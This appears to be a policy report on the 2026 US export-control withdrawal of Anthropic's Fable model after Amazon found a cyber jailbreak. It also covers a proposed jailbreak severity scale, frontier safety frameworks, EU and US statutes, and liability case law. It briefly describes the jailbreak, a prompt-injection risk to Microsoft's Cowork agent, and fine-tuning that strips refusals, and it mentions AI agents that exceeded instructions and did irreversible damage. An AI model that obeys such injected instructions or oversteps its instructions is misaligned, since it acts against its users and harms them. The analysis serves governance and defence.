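Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote instead that the administration had told Amodei about the jailbreak and asked him to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both accounts may be partly right, since there were several calls and Amodei reportedly argued in them that the bypass was narrow.

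In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. AWS removed Fable from Bedrock at Anthropic's request, and the model was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

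Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models altogether. This is a good inference, because officials had asked for a complete withdrawal that afternoon.

### Investor, distributor and competitor

Amazon had a lot to lose from the shutdown. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by then, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. As a distributor, Amazon also lost a product it had launched three days earlier.

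But Amazon also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI models, and it sells other developers' models on Bedrock. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group pointed out that Amazon was behind in the race to build the best models, so a setback for the leader did it little harm. Both reasoned from Amazon's incentives and offered no evidence of what Jassy intended.

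The reported facts mostly support the more charitable reading, that Amazon was worried about what it had found. Amazon went to Anthropic first, and Jassy's warning covered other labs too. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, though they think he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration got on. One Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

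AWS could have stopped serving Fable on Bedrock, yet no report suggests that it did so before Anthropic asked. This casts some doubt on the idea that Amazon considered the model an emergency. However, its contract may not have allowed it to stop, or Amazon may have thought the flaw called for a warning and a repair but not a withdrawal.

### How serious was the flaw?

Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would have left the model alone if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

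Officials may also have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. It is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said they never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. If officials did suspect this, Anthropic spent that Friday responding to only some of their concerns.

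Anthropic argued that Fable had done nothing unusual. The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models, and several found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which anyone could still use despite an American export order on Fable. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

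Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked for things defenders routinely ask for. An engineer who wants a model to repair a bank's software needs it to find the weak points first, and an attacker would want the same list. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed, including some from Google and Nvidia.

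On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better technical argument. It had an obvious interest in the result, but other people can repeat its comparisons, and many experts with no stake in Fable agreed with it. Officials still had some reason to worry about what might come next. Someone had got past the safeguards within three days, and the safeguards were restraining a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic answered that a narrow bypass reaches only borderline behaviour and leaves the most dangerous abilities blocked.

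The complaint about a slow response is weaker, because Anthropic's fix came more than two weeks later, so a 90-minute deadline left time only to switch the models off.

### The return

Talks had stalled by June 16. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. Ten days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable stayed offline. The change applied only to organisations named in an annex to his letter and to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government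 standoff*.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well Fable would resist other techniques. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and this one did to some extent, because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

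Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the original order is harder to justify.

In return for its models, Anthropic promised several things:

- early access for government testers to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
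- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research

Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic planned to bring Fable back on its own platforms on July 1 and on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock the same day.

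### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by July 3, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covered it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to score four things:

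- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then would have given attackers something new, but finding it today gives them nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

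If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, so the scale incorporates the company's position in the June argument. This is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little when five others can do the same thing. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss, because the same dangerous ability gets a lower score as the models already on the market improve. The draft also doesn't settle who decides when a developer and a government score a jailbreak differently, as Anthropic and the White House surely would have.

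### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

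OpenAI complied and opened the model to about 20 companies on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. This understated the government's role, because Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

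Amazon's Bedrock was one of the ways to access the preview, so for a few days Amazon could offer some customers OpenAI's newest model but not Anthropic's. Nothing suggests that Jassy foresaw this on June 11.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

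### Was this licensing?

The power to decide changed hands several times in June.

| Step | Who decided | What the others could do |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable, June 9 | Anthropic | Officials knew of the plan and reportedly did not object |
| Warning, June 11 | Amazon | Amazon could inform officials; it had no known right to block the model |
| Request to withdraw, June 12 | Anthropic, which refused | Officials could only persuade or threaten |
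| Directive, June 12 | Commerce Department | Anthropic could apply for licences, and chose to switch off access for everyone; AWS followed |
| Partial return of Mythos, June 26 | Commerce Department, which named the users | Anthropic could negotiate |
| Return of Fable, July 1 | Commerce lifted the controls; Anthropic set the timetable | The clouds waited for Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Officials approved each customer |

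The White House denies that it licenses AI models. President Trump's June 2 executive order set up voluntary testing before release and barred mandatory licensing. When reporters said GPT-5.6 had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, however, an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

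Lutnick's letter did require a licence, though only for access by foreigners. His authority to demand one is doubtful. He relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that his department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which using software remotely is not an export. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for an order that covered civilians in countries such as Canada.

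Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable users see only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival could copy some of Fable's abilities by training a model on those answers, but the essay finds little support for that argument in the existing rules. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

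Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that it had not needed an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

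That remark is a good reason to call the arrangement licensing in practice. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen what happened to a developer that refused a request. A formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and Anthropic had none of these on June 12. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the government used that power against Anthropic without those protections.

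## What safety duties do company frameworks and statutes place on each firm?

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable 5 because no US statute required a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The frameworks that AI companies publish and recent laws in the European Union, California and New York do set safety rules for releases, but nearly all of these rules bind the firm that trained the model. A firm that licenses a powerful model and ships it unchanged has much lighter safety duties, even if it is one of the largest companies in the world.

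### What the frameworks cover

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release a model. The main ones for the firms discussed so far are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The table quotes their scope. Google's wording comes from *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a Google DeepMind web page about its framework.

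| Company | Scope wording | Its own model, shipped by another firm | Another firm's model that it ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally" | Probably covered once OpenAI supplies it | Not covered |
| Anthropic | "all publicly deployed models" | Covered if the release is public | Not covered |
| Google | "our most advanced AI models" | Unclear | Apparently not covered |
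| Microsoft | "first party frontier model development at Microsoft" | Tested before Microsoft releases it | Covered only after heavy fine-tuning |
| Amazon | "frontier models developed by Amazon" | Tested before Amazon releases it | Not covered |

OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, so it can plan for Microsoft or AWS hosting the model. Its rules for the period after release fit partners less well. One reason for OpenAI to update a model's safety report is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" have made it riskier, but Microsoft's Copilot is not one of those systems. If Microsoft gave a GPT model new tools in Copilot, OpenAI might still have to revise the report under a more general rule that applies when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. But it would first have to learn about the change. OpenAI's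 older *Preparedness Framework* likewise concerns tests "before we deploy our models".

Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months and states no exception for models sold through a partner's cloud. It also has a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. The OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks have no such step. Anthropic's review is useful if it happens before signing, when the company can still refuse a term that would prevent it from updating a safeguard.

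However, the words "publicly deployed" leave a gap. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, was neither public nor purely internal, so on a plain reading Anthropic could leave it out of a Risk Report.

Under Amazon's framework, a model crosses the threshold for hacking ability if it helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Amazon's testers must then report to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. These rules did not apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic had built it. In Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure under an international reporting scheme, the company calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" but focuses on its own Nova models.

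Google also sells Claude, which its framework seems to exclude by using the word "our". It is less clear whether a model that Apple derives from Gemini still counts as Google's.

Only Microsoft has an explicit rule for other firms' models. It screens a third-party model for dangerous capabilities if it fine-tunes that model with more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the original figure is unknown, Microsoft uses a fixed threshold from EU guidance. A model that fails the screening gets a deeper assessment, and Microsoft's executives decide whether to release it. To approve release, they must find that its risk is low or medium after safeguards and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

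That rule doesn't cover an unmodified GPT model in a Microsoft product. Microsoft's framework doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body that was meant to review such models.

### Microsoft's release reviews

Microsoft reviews the products it builds on other firms' models. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system assigns the requirements that apply.

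The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases in the same period. It examines products that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Nearly 30% of its cases involved custom products.

One of the products it reviewed was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers. Reviewers worried that instructions hidden in a web page, for example, could trick the agent into acting against its user. The product team made Cowork treat outside material with caution and ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

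It is hard to tell from the totals how strict the reviews are. Microsoft doesn't report how many products its reviewers refused or delayed, and in one passage it describes the 2,500 cases as "submitted to receive guidance", which is easier to ignore than a requirement for approval.

Microsoft also rewrote its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and for the first time added a chapter on deploying other companies' AI. The Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft gives a third-party AI application to its employees or offers one to the public through its own websites and products. The team responsible has to:

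- check the original developer's account of the application's intended uses, limits and likely misuse
- stop if the use is on Microsoft's restricted list, and get a review if it is sensitive
- assess the risks of its own planned use and record why it decided to go ahead
- train the people who supervise the application and make sure they can override or halt it
- prepare for incidents and, where appropriate, tell the developer about problems

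These duties are sensible and address the gap in knowledge between the two firms. But the chapter covers finished applications, and a GPT model inside Copilot is only a component. Copilot is Microsoft's own application, so Microsoft's rules for developers apply to it. Under those rules, Microsoft tests the whole product, including any outside models.

By treating Copilot as its own product, Microsoft accepts responsibility for how it behaves. That doesn't mean Microsoft repeats the specialised tests that its framework requires for its own leading models, which check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. It presumably relies on OpenAI for those. This avoids expensive duplicate work, provided OpenAI tested something close to what Microsoft ships.

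### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the AI systems that companies build on it. A "provider" is a firm that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that builds a system on a model is a downstream provider, and a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses the finished system for work. The table shows who holds these roles for the maths tutor for schools.

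| Role under the Act | In the example | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The developer, if the model is powerful enough | Also testing, reducing severe risks, reporting serious incidents, protecting the model from theft | August 2, 2025 |
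| Provider of an AI system | The tutoring company | Make clear to pupils that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The tutoring company, if the tutor grades pupils | Also risk management, testing, record-keeping, a design that allows human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The school | Follow the instructions, supervise the system, stop using it and report if it appears dangerous | December 2, 2027 |

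The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which covers the leading models from all the big developers.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as education and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for those models with fines, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

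For a firm that builds on someone else's model, the most useful duty is in Article 53, which requires the developer to give the firm enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own obligations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail. It is voluntary, as MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to it. Companies that sign the transparency chapter promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

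Open-source developers are exempt from this duty unless their model has systemic risk. A company that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have no right to demand anything from the model's developer.

The system rules can put a legal duty on one firm while another has the technical means to meet it. Since August 2026, firms that generate images, audio or text have had to mark them as AI-made in a way software can detect, and firms that publish certain kinds of AI content have had to disclose it. Anthropic responded by marking all of Claude's output worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) points out that this helps a newsroom or advertising agency comply but leaves the agency legally responsible for its own disclosure.

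### When a firm takes over a provider's duties

Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a system that somebody else made if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a school licenses a general chatbot to help teachers write letters to parents, and the teachers start using it to grade essays. Grading is a high-risk use, so the school may have become a provider. It would then have to test the system, document it and manage its risks, and it probably has nobody who can do this.

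The original provider must then provide information and help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An acceptable-use clause can therefore change which duties each party has under the statute. A chatbot company that forbids grading has a good argument that it owes the school no help, whether or not it enforced the ban. Adding such a clause takes the company little effort and leaves the duties with the party least able to carry them out.

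A firm becomes the provider of a *model* under different rules. The main test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is computing power. A firm that modifies another firm's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Microsoft copied this fallback threshold into its framework.

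Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. One third of that is 5 × 10²⁵. The table shows what happens when other firms fine-tune the model by different amounts. The last column shows the result under California's law, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

| Calculations used in fine-tuning | Share of original | EU provider, if the original figure is known? | EU provider, if it is unknown? | Frontier developer in California? |
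|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1% | No | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | No | Yes | No |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is odd because the firm has done the same work in both EU columns, but it takes on a provider's duties only if it doesn't know how much computing power the developer used. Developers often keep that figure secret, so a firm's legal duties can depend on what the developer is willing to tell it.

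Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 still counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would be its provider in the EU.

Microsoft's version of DeepSeek R1 is far below the threshold. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples. Even at a generous estimate of 10,000 tokens each, those examples would total 4.6 billion tokens, and one pass through them would take about 0.03% of the original computing power.

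Yet that small amount of training changed what the model would refuse. Weakening safeguards takes so little computing power that the amount used is a poor sign of whether a firm has done it, though it is a reasonable sign that the firm has made a model much more capable. The threshold also rises with the size of the original model, so a firm can do the most retraining without becoming a provider when it starts from the most powerful models.

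A firm can also become a model's provider in two ways that don't require it to do much computing. A firm that commissions a model and markets it under its own name is the provider, even if another company trained it. This could apply to Apple if Google trained a custom version of Gemini for it, but the companies haven't disclosed enough to tell. A firm also becomes the provider if it builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution.

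### California and New York

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", firms that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

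- They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.
- They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish a more basic report and disclose incidents. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking its own framework. The wording of a framework's scope therefore has legal consequences, at least where the company uses that document to comply. OpenAI uses its framework this way, and names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework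 for SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promise to review partnership contracts, remains voluntary.

Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Supplying a model to one corporate partner can therefore be a deployment, even if no consumer has seen it. If OpenAI gave Microsoft a new frontier model to build into Bing, OpenAI would have to publish its report by the time it supplied the model, even if Bing launched with it later.

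Microsoft, as the licensee, would have no duties for that model, because it hadn't trained it. The statute requires a large developer to have a framework covering its own frontier models, and the legislature was evidently thinking of the firm that did the training. The wording leaves a small doubt about firms that train their own frontier models and also offer another firm's. Google makes Claude available to third parties through its cloud, so on a very literal reading it "deploys" Claude and should publish a report about it.

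New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment.

It also transferred a developer's duties to another firm if the developer gave that firm full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none. Neither Microsoft's licence from OpenAI nor any ordinary licence would have met that test, because the developer keeps its rights.

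Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the legislature did so in 2026. The amended act follows SB 53 on most points, including the $500 million revenue test, and drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Both laws bind the firms that train models, so a company that only licenses a model has no duties under either.

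### Options for firms further down the chain

Williams and colleagues examine whether the law should do more about firms that modify a model, and compare three options. These firms include those that add scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools or helps it work through long tasks.

The first option is to directly regulate the firms that modify models. A firm might have to test its modified model for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. Because there are many such firms, from individuals to large corporations, lawmakers would need criteria to pick out the few modifications that could raise risk to an unacceptable level.

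The second is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risk from modifications. The developer might have to add safeguards that are hard to remove, or limit how customers may fine-tune a model. This keeps the number of regulated firms small. But a developer can't foresee everything its customers might do, and if its precautions fail, the regulator may have no power over the firm that caused the problem. A cautious developer might also ban useful modifications along with dangerous ones.

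Under the third option, governments would publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without passing new regulation. Williams and colleagues doubt this would be enough by itself. They recommend that governments start with guidance, cover modification risks in any rules for original developers, and add narrow duties for downstream firms if those firms can still make a model unacceptably dangerous.

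The case for starting with the developer is that duties should go to whoever can carry them out. The five-person company with the letter-writing app could not test whether Claude helps people make biological weapons. It has no biologists, can't see the weights, and would be repeating work that Anthropic has already done. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation tends to burden small firms most. If lawmakers gave every business that uses a model a developer's duties, many would abandon their products, and safety would hardly improve.

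Under the same principle, that duties follow capability and information, Microsoft would instead have many duties for the OpenAI models it ships. Its AI Red Team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Over the past year Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general testing, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has rights to OpenAI's weights and knows how people use Copilot.

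### The capable licensee

Williams and colleagues deliberately leave out firms that use a model as it is, so their proposals would not cover Microsoft when it ships an unmodified GPT model. Neither do most of the existing rules:

- Microsoft's framework requires no capability screening, because Microsoft neither developed the model nor fine-tuned it heavily.
- The EU AI Act treats Microsoft as the provider of a system. For a general assistant, that mostly means telling people that they are dealing with AI.
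- SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the duties for that model on OpenAI.

Only Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard clearly requires a safety review of the product before release, and Microsoft can rewrite it. Bing is a partial exception in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess certain risks to society before adding features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. No such rule covers a chatbot in an office program.

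OpenAI's testing of the model, however thorough, is not enough, because Microsoft's product can behave differently from the model alone. Microsoft can connect the model to a company's files and email, let it act for hours without supervision, and replace OpenAI's filters with its own. None of this uses any training computation, so it doesn't count towards the one-third threshold. OpenAI itself treats the results of its capability tests as a lower bound, and the firm that later adds better scaffolding is often the licensee.

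The laws also do little to make licensees and distributors share what they discover. Neither state law would have required Amazon to tell Anthropic about the flaw in Fable's safeguards. SB 53's incident rules bind developers and mostly concern past harm, stolen weights, or loss of control over a model. A jailbreak that a distributor finds in its own laboratory is none of these. Anthropic's ability to repair the flaw depended on Amazon choosing to report it or on their private contract.

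Even fewer safety duties apply when the customer is a military. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a contractor that builds a targeting system on another firm's model is bound only by procurement rules, the contract and the law of war.

Lawmakers could spare small firms by limiting a licensee duty to companies that ship a model with systemic risk and exceed a certain revenue or number of users. SB 53 similarly reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A large licensee might have to test the finished product for the dangers that its tools and filters could affect, and report serious flaws to the developer. Microsoft already does much of this testing voluntarily. The duty would duplicate some testing and lead to arguments about which firm's results to believe.

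A threshold for firms that alter a model's safeguards would have to depend on what the modification does to the model rather than on the firm's size, because a few people with no revenue can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and publish the result. Someone would have to measure the modification's effect, and a three-person firm is unlikely to do so unless asked.

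## Who pays when a model built by one firm and shipped by another does harm?

A firm with no statutory duty to test a model may still have to pay for the harm the model does. Liability law usually determines who pays after an injured person sues, but the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to take care beforehand. American courts have only begun to apply existing liability rules to AI. In the best-known case, over the death of a Florida teenager, a judge let claims proceed against both the chatbot company and Google, but the parties settled before trial.

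### Negligence, defective products and component parts

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. The duty covers risks that the defendant could foresee and control. This test is hard to apply to AI, which often fails in ways nobody predicted. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or can explain itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues instead that a firm needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and this view fits the case law better. In published incidents, AI agents have exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a firm that deploys one can foresee that kind of harm.

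It is harder to say how much care is enough. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. A judgment could give developers one of the first court rulings on how much care is enough.

Deployers and their suppliers have both had legal setbacks. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent.

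Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A plaintiff who sues over software must first persuade the court that software is a product, and then that the defendant made it.

A separate rule covers firms that made only a part. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable in two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
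- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier of cracked brake discs pays under the first rule. An engine supplier normally pays nothing if the engine is sound and the carmaker puts it in a chassis too light to hold it, unless the supplier helped design how the engine fits the car. A model that gives everybody dangerous medical advice is like the cracked disc, while a model that talks acceptably to adults but that another firm puts in a teddy bear is more like the engine.

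### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them from fiction. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

Google did not run the app, so Garcia's lawyers had to connect Google to the harm through the technology. According to her complaint, the founders of Character Technologies developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start their company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to Character's model and rehired the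 founders.

On May 21, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court decided only whether they would support a valid claim.

The court found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. It treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and words in the conversations. Her design claims included that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the court was not prepared to call that output speech at this early stage.

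Garcia alleged that Google engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court held that these allegations, if true, were enough to support the component claim, though Google would not be liable merely because Character used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. A Google spokesperson denied the allegations, telling Law360 in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed any component of the app.

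Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. The court accepted that Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models could support an inference that Google knew of the wrong. The court also distinguished Google's services, which Google had allegedly adapted to Character's needs, from a social network that anyone can join.

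A developer that sells the same API to thousands of customers should therefore face less risk of liability than one that tailors a model for a partner. But engineers who help a deployer fit safeguards are also participating in the integration, and a developer that studies its model's dangers creates evidence that it knew of them. Under these two doctrines, a developer may be in a stronger legal position if it does neither. Negligence law creates the opposite incentive, since a firm that ignored an obvious risk has a poor defence.

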